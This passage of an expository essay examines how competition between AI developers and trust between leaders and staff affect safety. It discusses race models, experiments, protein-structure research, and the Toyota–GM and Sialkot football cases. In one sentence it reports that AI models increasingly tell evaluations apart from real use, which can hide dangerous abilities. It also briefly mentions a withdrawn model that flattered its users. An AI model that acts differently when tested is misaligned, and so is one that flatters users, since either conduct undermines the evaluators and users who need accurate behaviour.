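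The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2, where the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity. More surprisingly, it also rises with information about how capable the teams are. By contrast, learning that a rival is careful could persuade a firm in the two-firm example to be careful too.

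However, extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or enmity for AI companies and the model's race ends at a single finish line. Real developers release an AI system, watch what goes wrong and start on the next. The model also assumes that every precaution lowers a team's score, which is less true of monitoring than of tests before a launch. The result most likely to apply to real developers is that a leader takes more care when it is further ahead.

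### Why rivals don't simply agree to be careful

If both firms would be better off being careful, they have a reason to look for a way to make that happen. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, called this a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They use "cooperating" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of care while still competing on everything else.

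They also said that some collective action problems are good for the public. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, and competition law exists partly to prevent them from agreeing to do so. A race that lowers safety is different because it also harms outsiders.

Let *p* be a firm's confidence that its rival will cooperate. Askell and colleagues assume that the firm cooperates if

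*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Here *a* is a firm's payoff when both are careful, *b* when it alone is careful, *c* when it alone is fast, and *d* when both are fast. In the two-firm example without *K*, these are 47.5, 19, 64 and 40. Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b*, or lowers *c* or *d*, makes cooperation more likely. *K* works mainly by lowering *c* and *d*.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, illustrates some of these with examples from other industries. When the European Union required lead-free solder, *b* was high: a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't, because the other could not sell its products there. With USB connectors, *c* is low because a company that departs from the standard ends up with a product that fits almost nothing. In both cases,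 a firm can reasonably follow the standard without knowing much about its rivals' intentions.

AI developers also compete with each other repeatedly, which should encourage caution, because a firm that cuts corners this year may find its rivals doing the same next year. But rivals can only respond to what they notice. Askell and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement, which leaves rivals with no clear violation to respond to. Internal practices are especially hard to observe. From outside, the 1 June launch in the earlier example looked like any other. The same difficulty affects conditional commitments, in which a developer promises a safety measure only if its rivals take it too.

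Wrongly suspecting a rival of carelessness is then as damaging as the rival actually being careless. A firm that mistakenly believes its rival has cut its tests may cut its own, and if the rival finds out, it will cut its tests too.

Askell and colleagues described the scenarios they analyzed as fairly pessimistic and did not claim that AI development must follow them. In these scenarios, being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many markets, however, later entrants do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also have no end, with firms competing for years to stay ahead. A firm with a large lead in such a race has less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues also treated companies as purely profit-seeking to study a bad case, but they doubted that this is true and warned that treating companies this way can help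 make it true.

### The case that the market rewards safety

The two-firm example leaves out customers, who are the main reason to think competition could make products safer. OpenAI's summary points out that people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. A firm that sells something dangerous can lose sales, damage its reputation and lose lawsuits. Competition makes the threats to sales and reputation stronger, because unhappy customers can switch to another firm.

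Suppose customers in the example distrust rushed products, so that a fast winner earns less than 100 even without a disaster. If it earns less than about 74, a firm does best by being careful when its rival is careful, so both firms can settle on care. If it earns less than 47.5, a firm does best by being careful whatever its rival does, so both will be careful.

Drug companies also race to be first, but they don't generally compete by selling untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. On this view, racing is dangerous mainly where those forces are weak, and Askell and colleagues give several reasons to think they are weaker for AI.

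Customers can't punish a company for carelessness they can't detect. Users of an AI model are in much the same position as airline passengers, who can't inspect the aviation software. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers may also miss dangerous abilities before release.

Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the developer. In 2018 Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, which people could use to invade others' privacy or suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues use this case to explain why a company that wants to build in safeguards may not find them worth the money if nobody can hold it responsible for misuse.

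Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger harm doesn't increase the threat of a lawsuit. Damages are also paid only after the harm occurs, so they are poorly suited to disasters that can't be undone.

Askell and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT existed, and developers now have far more customers to lose. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, which shows how quickly a company can act on a fault that users notice. But pressure from customers helps mainly with faults that affect them directly, since few would choose a model because it is harder to steal or refuses to help build a weapon.

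### Who invests in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a version of the market case. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms, which build it into competing products. A travel agency, for example, might use it for a customer-service chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations. These accidents cost the agency money, and both the provider and the agencies can make them rarer by paying for more safety training.

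The provider first decides how much to invest. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

The firms that use the model invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so most of its gain comes at their expense. With two firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas put the firms' safety target about 15% above the industry's best level. With five firms, the gap is about 53%. Competition increases investment in safety here, unlike in a race, because safety helps a firm win customers without slowing it down.

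The provider's safety work benefits all the firms, but the provider receives only the share of that benefit it can secure in fees, so it may invest too little. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates alone. Stronger competition among the firms can also reduce total safety training, because it lowers the profits that a safer model would increase.

The first result doesn't show that investing more than the industry's optimum is enough for society, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never delays a product. Most importantly, the model has a single provider, while frontier developers, who are mostly in the provider's position, have rivals. Tsoy's analysis does add a reason for them to underinvest that is unrelated to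 racing, since much of the benefit of a safer AI model goes to the companies that build on it.

### People in a simulated race

People may not choose to rush, even when a model shows that rushing is the best reply. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

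In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned a player 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

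Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. One reason may be that a single extra Unsafe move is enough to win. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds could expect 99 units.

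Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither held up. People in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a person's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict Unsafe choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often. But its members also came from a different mix of countries, and regressions that accounted for this and for the pairing found no clear effect of the maximum risk.

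In an exploratory regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That fits the two-firm example with an intermediate *K*, where each firm copies what it expects of the other. The result is not conclusive, because some pairs may simply have consisted of two reckless people. In the preregistered regression, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

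The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been playing alone. The participants also risked a few pounds of their own, whereas an AI developer may put strangers at risk, and its testers, managers and investors may disagree. The experiment does show that many people will take a large risk to win a race with small stakes. It also makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that they respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves.

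There is also no good experimental evidence yet on what happens with more rivals. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with AI models as players, in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some players could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so the results are a weak test of what Armstrong and colleagues predicted about companies.

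### Pressure and care in real organisations

The higher injury rates at American firms that narrowly met earnings forecasts suggest that physical safety can suffer when a company is struggling to meet a financial target. But that pressure came from investors, and a firm can face it without a close rival, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a rival's progress would lead an AI developer to neglect safety. The finding may also understate how far a developer would go, because injured employees can complain, leave or raise the company's insurance costs, and the people an AI model harms may be able to do none of these things.

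The best study of rivals themselves, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. The field is unusually well suited to research on haste because scientists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. These scores make it possible to separate the quality of a team's work from the importance of the protein.

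Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most teams, and haste to do the most harm to work on those proteins as a result. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein's structure, using what was known about the protein beforehand, such as its type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers on it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

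The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to have teams racing each other. Researchers finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist, the quality gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in time was no longer clear.

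The poor quality might instead arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for the size of the molecule made little difference, but size is only one kind of difficulty. Hill and Stein's stronger evidence comes from structural genomics groups. The US government funds these groups to map a wide variety of proteins, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures, so they had less reason to race. If difficulty explained the link between a protein's promise and poor quality, the link should have been just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker.

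Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked researchers in several sciences about hypothetical projects and randomly varied how much competition the projects faced. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, but the answers are consistent with the archival data, and the random variation rules out project difficulty as the cause.

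This evidence is closer to the case of AI than the rest. The scientists were skilled people with reputations to protect, but they competed on speed and cut back on checking. If the same holds for AI developers, the capabilities that most companies are pursuing would be the ones they test least thoroughly, relative to the time thorough testing would need.

A poor protein structure is visible in its scores, and other teams can redo the work. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost of typically $120,000 per structure and $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. A fault in an AI model, by contrast, may stay hidden until it does harm, and the harm may be impossible to repair. But AI developers have a reason for care that the scientists lacked, because a developer whose model fails in public can lose customers, while a bad structure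 rarely hurts the scientists who publish it.

The scientists also rushed, even though losing a race was far from disastrous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though it received less attention. AI developers are in a similar position, since several of them can sell comparable models at the same time. In the two-firm example, a valuable second place was enough to make both firms careful. The protein data suggest that a smaller gap between first and second can still reduce care somewhat, particularly where people can drop one check at a time instead of having to choose between being careful and being fast.

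## Trust between leaders and staff as an informal contract

Race models treat a company as a single player that chooses how careful to be. But inside a developer, a tester notices something odd, a manager decides whether to have it investigated, and an executive decides whether to delay the launch. Even an executive who wants careful launches depends on staff who may have learned to keep bad news to themselves.

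### Why firms fail at practices they want

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, asked why firms that know of a better practice, want it and pay for it still fail to adopt it. Writers had produced more than 300 books about Toyota, yet many carmakers struggled for years to copy its methods. There are four possible answers:

- **Perception.** Managers don't know that they are behind.
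- **Inspiration.** They know they are behind but not what to do about it.
- **Motivation.** They know what to do but have too little reason to do it.
- **Administration.** They know what to do and are trying to do it, but they can't get the organisation to go along.

Gibbons and Henderson added administration to the problems of perception, inspiration and motivation that other researchers had already studied. The race models describe a problem of motivation, and a manager who reads too much into ten clean releases has a problem of perception, but administration matters even when leaders have neither problem.

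On this account, many valuable practices are difficult because they rely on actions nobody can specify in advance. The drug company Merck wanted its scientists to behave almost like academics, because researchers who published and went to conferences kept up with discoveries that could lead to new drugs. But it also needed them to help find those drugs. No formula could set how many papers a scientist should write, or determine whether a particular conference was research or a holiday. If a company can't describe an action, it can't put it in an enforceable contract, and if it pays for something easier to measure, people tend to game the measure. It therefore has to rely on a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value their future dealings.

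### An odd result in the week before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Monday. On the Tuesday before, an engineer sees test results in which the model refuses dangerous requests in ordinary text but sometimes answers them when they are in a spreadsheet. The test is probably faulty, but checking would take several colleagues three days, and if the problem is in the model, the launch will have to wait.

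No written rule settles what an employee who notices an anomaly should do. If she had to report every anomaly, reviewers would get more reports than they could handle. Limiting the rule to serious anomalies would still require her to judge which ones are serious. A bonus for each report would encourage trivial reports, and staff would be less likely to look for faults if they were penalised for missing them. The company therefore needs her judgement, and she will offer it only if she expects her manager to respond sensibly.

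Toyota has a similar arrangement on its assembly lines. Any worker who sees a problem can pull the "andon cord" to call a supervisor, and the line may stop if the supervisor can't fix it quickly. Gibbons and Henderson describe how workers and supervisors could each keep or break the agreement behind the cord, and how each could punish the other. The engineer and her manager have much the same options.

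| | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it | Punishes the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Reports results that may justify a delay, and says how sure she is | Stays quiet to avoid trouble, or raises trivial doubts to gain time | Does only what the written procedure requires, or leaves |
| Manager | Has someone investigate, and accepts some false alarms | Ignores the report, or marks her down as difficult | Leaves her out of launch decisions |

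### When it pays leaders to keep a promise

Suppose a company's leaders promise the safety team two weeks and a fixed share of computing power before the one major launch each year. In Gibbons and Henderson's basic model, leaders who keep the promise earn *C* every year. If they break it, they earn a larger amount, *D*, once, but staff then stop cooperating and the leaders earn only *P*, which is less than *C*, in every later year.

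Let *r* be the discount rate per year, so that 1 next year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) today. A payment of 1 in every future year is then worth 1/*r* today. Leaders do better by keeping the promise if

*C* + *C*/*r* > *D* + *P*/*r*,

which rearranges to

*r* < (*C* − *P*) / (*D* − *C*).

The numerator is what leaders lose in each later year if they break the promise, and the denominator is what they gain immediately.

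Suppose *C* is $10 million, *P* is $4 million and *D* is $25 million. Leaders who take the team's two weeks and computing power gain an extra $15 million now and lose $6 million in every later year. They keep the promise as long as *r* is below 6/15, or 40%. Being first is worth more when a rival is about to launch, and if that raises *D* to $40 million, the limit falls to 6/30, or 20%.

These limits look generous, because few firms discount the future at 20% a year. But *r* also reflects the chance that the relationship won't last. The leaders or the team may leave, the company may reorganise, or people may expect AI itself to change their work beyond recognition. Let *q* be the chance each year that the relationship ends, and let the interest rate be 3%. A dollar that depends on the relationship is then worth (1 − *q*)/1.03 today if it is due next year, so

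*r* = (0.03 + *q*) / (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 5%, *r* is 8.4%. At *q* = 20%, it is 28.8%, which is above the limit in a race but below the limit without one.

| Value to leaders today, in $ million | Keep the promise | Break it with no close rival (*D* = 25) | Break it in a race (*D* = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance a year that the relationship ends | 128.8 | 72.5 | 87.5 |
| 20% chance a year that it ends | 44.8 | 38.9 | 53.9 |

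Breaking the promise is worthwhile only when there is both a race and a 20% chance that the relationship ends. A company with a settled team could keep its promises through a race. A company could also lose many of its staff in a year without a race and still keep its promises, then break them in the next race. During a race, breaking the promise becomes worthwhile when *q*, the chance that the relationship ends, exceeds about 14%. A later section therefore examines how long leaders and staff in AI companies expect to work together.

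The result also depends on whether leaders notice what they lose. When a safety team stops volunteering odd results, leaders may think it has stopped finding any, and its launches may go more smoothly. If leaders think an uncooperative team would still be worth $8 million a year, the limit falls to 13% without a race and under 7% with one. A race alone would then be enough to make them break the promise, even with a settled team.

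Leaders may also keep part of a promise. In a variant of the model, the two sides cooperate fully when the temptation to cheat is low and partially when it is high. Price-fixing firms seem to do something similar. Rotemberg and Saloner, whose work Gibbons and Henderson cite, found that profit margins shrank in booms, when undercutting the other firms would win the most business. An AI developer might likewise give its testers two weeks when competition is weak and four days when a rival is about to launch. Such an arrangement could last for years, with testing cut short whenever a deadline is tight.

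Some evidence supports the model's basic predictions. In a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. A study of 161 countries found that governments were more likely to seize foreign-owned oil assets when oil prices were high, which raises *D*, and when political institutions were weak, which raises *P* by making punishment milder. But neither study is about managers and their staff. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *What Do Managers Do?*, concede that there is very little comparable work inside organisations. Field experiments, covered in the next section, now provide some.

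The model also assumes that staff can see a breach and will withhold cooperation for as long as the relationship lasts. In a real company, people forgive, new colleagues never heard the promise, and a team may not find out where its computing power went. For all these reasons, leaders lose less by breaking a promise than they do in the example.

### Whether staff believe the promise and know what it means

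The calculation shows when leaders would want to keep a promise, but staff can't see *C*, *D* or *P*. They have to judge whether leaders will keep it (the problem of credibility), and both sides need the same understanding of what it requires (the problem of clarity).

Credibility is hard to build partly because good and bad leaders sometimes act alike. When leaders cut the testing period, they may be exploiting the team, or the company may be about to run out of money, and the team often can't tell which. In a model by Li and Matouschek, which Gibbons and Henderson summarise, only the employer knows how costly it is to pay a promised bonus. When the employer doesn't pay, the worker gradually reduces effort, even if the employer had a genuine reason, because otherwise the employer could claim hardship every time. Effort recovers once the employer can afford to make up for the missed bonuses.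 By analogy, a leader who takes a week from the testers in an emergency might repair some of the damage by giving them two extra weeks afterwards.

Clarity is hard to achieve because there is so much to understand. An engineer who gets an odd result has to know whether it is worth reporting, what her manager could do with the report, how a delay would affect him, and what would happen if either of them let the other down. People learn their own tasks by doing them, but they can't learn the consequences of a breach that way while the agreement is working well, because nobody breaks it. For example, a tester who has worked only on launches that were ready on time has never seen what leaders do when testing would cause a delay.

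A misunderstanding can therefore stay hidden for years. After Credit Suisse took control of the American investment bank First Boston, the whole industry did badly for two years, and the bank's bonuses were low but similar to those elsewhere. In the third year the bank did better than before but worse than its competitors, and its bonuses rose but were lower than theirs. The bankers said the understanding had been to match the market, while the Swiss owners said it had been to pay for performance, and many prominent bankers left. Both rules had led to the same bonuses in the first two years, so nobody had needed to discuss the difference.

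A promise of "enough time to test" carries the same risk. Leaders may take it to mean two weeks except in an emergency, while testers think the two weeks matter most in an emergency. Rapid hiring can make this worse. In one model that Gibbons and Henderson describe, people pass on unwritten knowledge only through shared experience, and an organisation that grows too fast may still lack a full common understanding after it stops growing.

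Credibility and clarity also affect each other. When one side does something unexpected, the other has to decide whether it was a misunderstanding or a betrayal. Testers who already distrust their leaders will see betrayal and hold back. Leaders who think they kept their word will then feel that staff are punishing them for nothing, and may retaliate. A vague promise is also harder to believe, because leaders can break it and say they meant something else.

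The welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric handled a misunderstanding better than Credit Suisse did. For decades, bonuses set at managers' discretion had made up roughly half of its workers' pay. In 1992 the Cleveland plant had an excellent year, but losses abroad left the company with an overall loss of $46 million. Nobody had ever had to settle whether bonuses depended on Cleveland's results or the whole company's. Managers accepted the Cleveland workers' view that their own plant's results should count, and the company borrowed to pay $52 million in bonuses. The next year, workers gave up weekends and holidays to raise the plant's output from about 75% of capacity to nearly full. They also had their own jobs and bonuses to protect, so gratitude may not have been the main reason. Still, paying bonuses despite the loss gave workers evidence of managers' commitment that payments in good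 years could not provide.

Writing better promises may help, but apparently not by itself. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021), pairs of buyers and sellers traded repeatedly, knowing that the game would change but not how. Each pair could first write a non-binding agreement. Pairs that agreed on a broad principle earned more after the change than pairs that agreed on a narrow rule for the game they already knew.

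This might only mean that pairs who were good at cooperating also tended to choose principles. To test this, Gibbons and colleagues nudged other pairs towards principles. More of these pairs wrote a principle, and more delivered the efficient quality right after the change. But some buyers then paid less than the sellers expected, the pairs fell into conflict, and their long-run earnings were no higher. If AI developers are similar, a company that copies a rival's statement of safety principles may not get the shared expectations that go with it.

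### Toyota and General Motors

The fullest account of a company failing to copy such an agreement comes from Helper and Henderson (2014), who studied the decline of General Motors (GM). Between 1980 and 2009, GM's share of the American car market fell from 46% to 20%, and the company then went bankrupt. GM had money to invest, and from 1980 to 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined value of Toyota and Honda at the time.

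Toyota expected its assembly workers to spot defects, stop the line if necessary and suggest improvements, even ones that could eliminate their own jobs. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Managers had to trust workers not to stop the line just to get a rest, and workers had to trust that nobody would punish them for stopping it. GM, by contrast, had long treated workers as interchangeable and left quality to inspectors at the end of the line.

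In 1984, GM and Toyota formed a joint venture, NUMMI, which let GM observe Toyota's methods from the inside. It used a Californian plant that GM had closed two years earlier. Under GM, unexcused absence at the plant had often exceeded 20%, and the workers had over 1,000 unresolved grievances. Toyota rehired the union's leaders, and 99% of the first assembly workers had worked there before. The plant went on to match the productivity and quality of Toyota's plants in Japan. This suggests that the workforce probably hadn't caused the old plant's problems, though people who have already lost their jobs once may try unusually hard to keep them.

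At first the workers doubted Toyota's promise not to lay them off. In 1987 and 1988 the plant was running at less than 65% of capacity, but Toyota kept all its shop-floor workers. It sent them to training, gave them maintenance work that contractors had been doing, and put some in teams that designed the production process for the next vehicle model. Union officials then began to suggest ways to cut costs, and Toyota let union leaders order supplies without asking management. In the terms of the model, workers could see that Toyota had kept its promise when *D* was unusually high.

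GM wanted the same results, so a vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. Some GM factories installed the cord, but supervisors shouted at workers who pulled it. In 1984 the company said it wanted teams and joint problem-solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new union contract to cut jobs. Workers who had read the memo had good reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

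In 1990, managers at GM's parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, told workers that suggestions were welcome and trained them to track quality. The workers responded with many suggestions and carefully completed charts, but management had not assigned anyone to read them. The workers felt betrayed and soon went back to their old habits. An AI developer could make the same mistake by opening a channel for staff concerns without giving anyone time to investigate them.

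In 1991, during a recession, GM's North American business lost nearly $5 billion. Robert Stempel, the chief executive, had been one of the main supporters of Toyota's methods, but he couldn't persuade the board or investors that the losses were not a sign of complacency. He announced that GM would close 21 plants and cut 74,000 jobs. Whatever workers thought of his intentions, they had learned that his support would not protect their jobs in a bad year. GM took more than 20 years to adopt Toyota's methods, largely through managers who had trained at NUMMI or at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company.

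Helper and Henderson acknowledge that it is hard to separate credibility from clarity in this history. GM also had problems of perception, since its leaders denied for much of the 1970s and 1980s that Toyota was better. Some of the evidence comes from interviews long after the event. The strongest evidence is the contrast between the old plant and NUMMI, because most of the workers were the same. However, Toyota changed training, job design and management at NUMMI all at once.

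Competition can either strengthen or weaken trust. While GM had few serious rivals, it could profit from treating suppliers as replaceable, because that stopped them from bargaining for a share of its high profits. Competition from Japan reduced those profits and made cooperation more valuable. But in a model by Powell, which Gibbons and Henderson discuss, competition can have the opposite effect because lower prices leave less profit to share, so each side has less to lose if the relationship breaks down. For an AI developer, a race raises the payoff from breaking promises to staff (*D*), but rivals could also raise the payoff from keeping them (*C*) if customers leave companies whose models visibly fail.

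On a Toyota assembly line with hundreds of workstations, workers have many chances to see what happens when somebody pulls the cord to stop the line, and most stops are short. An AI developer may have only a few major launches a year, so staff get few chances to learn how leaders will respond to a safety concern, and each delay sets the company back more.

### Goodwill, psychological safety and safety culture

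"Trust" usually includes a belief that the other person cares, as it does between friends, and not just a calculation about what they will do. Gibbons and Henderson would rather call their idea "assurance", because it requires only that breaking a promise would hurt the person who made it. An engineer might rely on a director she dislikes because he needs to keep her team. She might also be fond of a director and still expect him to cut her tests when the chief executive calls.

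Psychological safety is the belief among team members that they can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question, without being humiliated or punished. The concept's current form comes largely from the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who wrote about it in 1999. It mainly concerns what happens to the person who speaks, whereas a relational contract also covers what others do with the information. The workers at Trenton felt free to send in many suggestions, but the effort failed because nobody read them. Similarly, members of an AI safety team could be open and friendly with one another but have no reason to believe that executives would delay a launch.

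Safety culture, a term that became common after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, is broader still. It covers the values, beliefs and habits about safety that people in an organisation share. Some of these don't depend on anyone's promise. For example, a technician may check a valve twice because everyone does, without thinking about rewards.

Careful testing that comes from habit or shared values should last for a while after a race begins, but testing that depends on a relational contract could stop abruptly, even with the same people in the same jobs, because breaking the promise has become more profitable. Most companies probably have some of each. Gibbons and Henderson leave open whether personal trust makes relational contracts easier to build or substitutes for them.

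### Staff who would speak up anyway

Many people work on AI safety because they fear what the technology could do. They may report faults regardless of the effect on their careers, so an informal contract seems to explain little about why they report them.

The model can accommodate this because Gibbons and Henderson count status, autonomy, belonging and the sense of making a difference as payoffs, along with money. Broadening the payoffs risks making the theory impossible to refute, since any behaviour will fit if they can include anything. But the theory still makes the testable prediction that committed staff should report less after leaders have ignored them, because reporting no longer makes a difference.

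Conviction among staff also can't replace a promise from leaders. A dedicated tester still needs computing power, and only someone with authority can move a launch date. Leaders may even be tempted to break their word because staff are committed. If the testers will work through the night to finish their checks regardless, leaders lose little by taking away their two weeks. That raises *P*, as does leaders' failure to notice that staff have gone quiet. The effect reverses if committed staff are more likely to resign or go public when leaders let them down.

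Leaders' conviction helps more directly. Suppose the leaders in the worked example would regret a broken promise as much as losing $10 million. In a race, *D* then falls from $40 million to $30 million, and the limit on *r* rises from 20% to 30%. That is just enough to preserve cooperation when the relationship has a 20% chance of ending each year. Sincere leaders and a lasting relationship can therefore partly substitute for each other.

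### When close ties keep people quiet

Trust can also make a company less safe. People who like their colleagues may not want to spoil a launch that everyone has worked on for months, and a reviewer who trusts the testers may not look closely at their results. The psychologist Irving Janis called it "groupthink" when a close group values agreement so much that its members stop examining alternatives.

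This objection is strongest against goodwill. Leaders promise the engineer with the odd result that she won't be punished for disagreeing, so if she believes them, she should disagree more often. A relational contract can also be strict. One manager at a supplier told researchers that its relationship with Toyota was not "cozy". Helper and Henderson report that Toyota and Honda collected more data on their suppliers' performance than GM did, and that Toyota gave less business to suppliers that missed its targets and eventually dropped those that didn't improve. But Toyota used the data mainly to find the causes of problems. A developer could have a second team repeat some of its testers' work without treating every discrepancy as misconduct.

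Even so, Toyota was slow to respond to customers' concerns about quality, which contributed to its troubles in 2010. Good relations on the factory floor evidently don't guarantee that bad news from elsewhere will reach the people in charge. Toyota's promises also didn't cover the many temporary workers on its lines, who had little job security. Contractors who test AI models may be in a similar position, because someone who expects to leave in three months has little future with the company to protect.

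A relational contract can also be an agreement to stay silent. Price-fixing firms keep their promises to one another at their customers' expense. The "liars' club", in which engineers all overstated their progress, also rested on a stable understanding. A safety team and its leaders could reach a similar one, in which the team raises only faults that are quick to fix and the leaders protect its budget in return. Both sides would keep their word, but the people outside the company who bear the risk would have no part in the agreement.

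## Experiments on how cooperation inside a firm affects adoption

Toyota and General Motors differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Experiments make causes easier to identify, because researchers change something in randomly chosen workplaces and leave the others alone. Economists have run such experiments in football-making workshops, at a trucking company and in clothing factories. None of these firms builds AI, so how far the results apply to AI developers depends on why each practice succeeded or failed.

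### A cutting tool that workers kept out of use

Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. Cutters use a metal die to stamp the panels from sheets of artificial leather. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) tested a die they had invented, which fits the ball's pentagons more tightly onto the sheet. It lowers total costs by about 1% in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

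In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, gave 18 others its value in cash, and gave 79 nothing. They expected the 35 to start using it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the 79 firms that received nothing had also passed 1,000. It was among the city's largest producers and had ordered 32 of the dies.

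When the researchers asked firms why they weren't using the die, ten of the 18 that answered gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. Over 90% of firms paid cutters a fixed sum per ball, and in later tests the new die took 27% longer per sheet. Pentagons take up roughly a third of cutting time, so a cutter working the same hours would finish about 8% fewer balls and lose about $12 from a monthly income of $150. The typical firm would save $413 a month, many times what its two or three cutters would lose together. The large firm that bought the die on its own initiative paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

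Owners mostly didn't know how much they could gain from the die, because they relied on the cutters to tell them. One cutter told the researchers privately that the die gave him 10 to 12 extra pieces per sheet. When the owner asked, he said 2 to 4.

Atkin and colleagues' model explains why owners listened to cutters who had a reason to mislead them. In the model, an owner hears of a new die but doesn't know whether it is faster, slower but cheaper to use, or slower with no savings. Owner and cutter both want the first kind and reject the last, so they disagree only about a die that is slower but saves money. The cutter's advice is therefore often worth following, and he can use the owner's trust to convince him that the money-saving die is useless. He would have no reason to do so if his pay rose whenever a new die lowered costs.

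In September 2013 the researchers tested this idea on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At 15 firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a payment of about a month's income if each could show the owner that he had mastered the new method. The other 16 firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In each group, 13 firms were not yet using the die. Within six months, five of the 13 offered the payment had adopted it, and none of the 13 in the comparison group had. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 32 percentage points. The estimate fell to 27 points after about a year, by which time one comparison firm had adopted the die. The sample is tiny, but no other way of dividing the 31 firms into groups of 15 and 16 would have produced a larger short-run effect.

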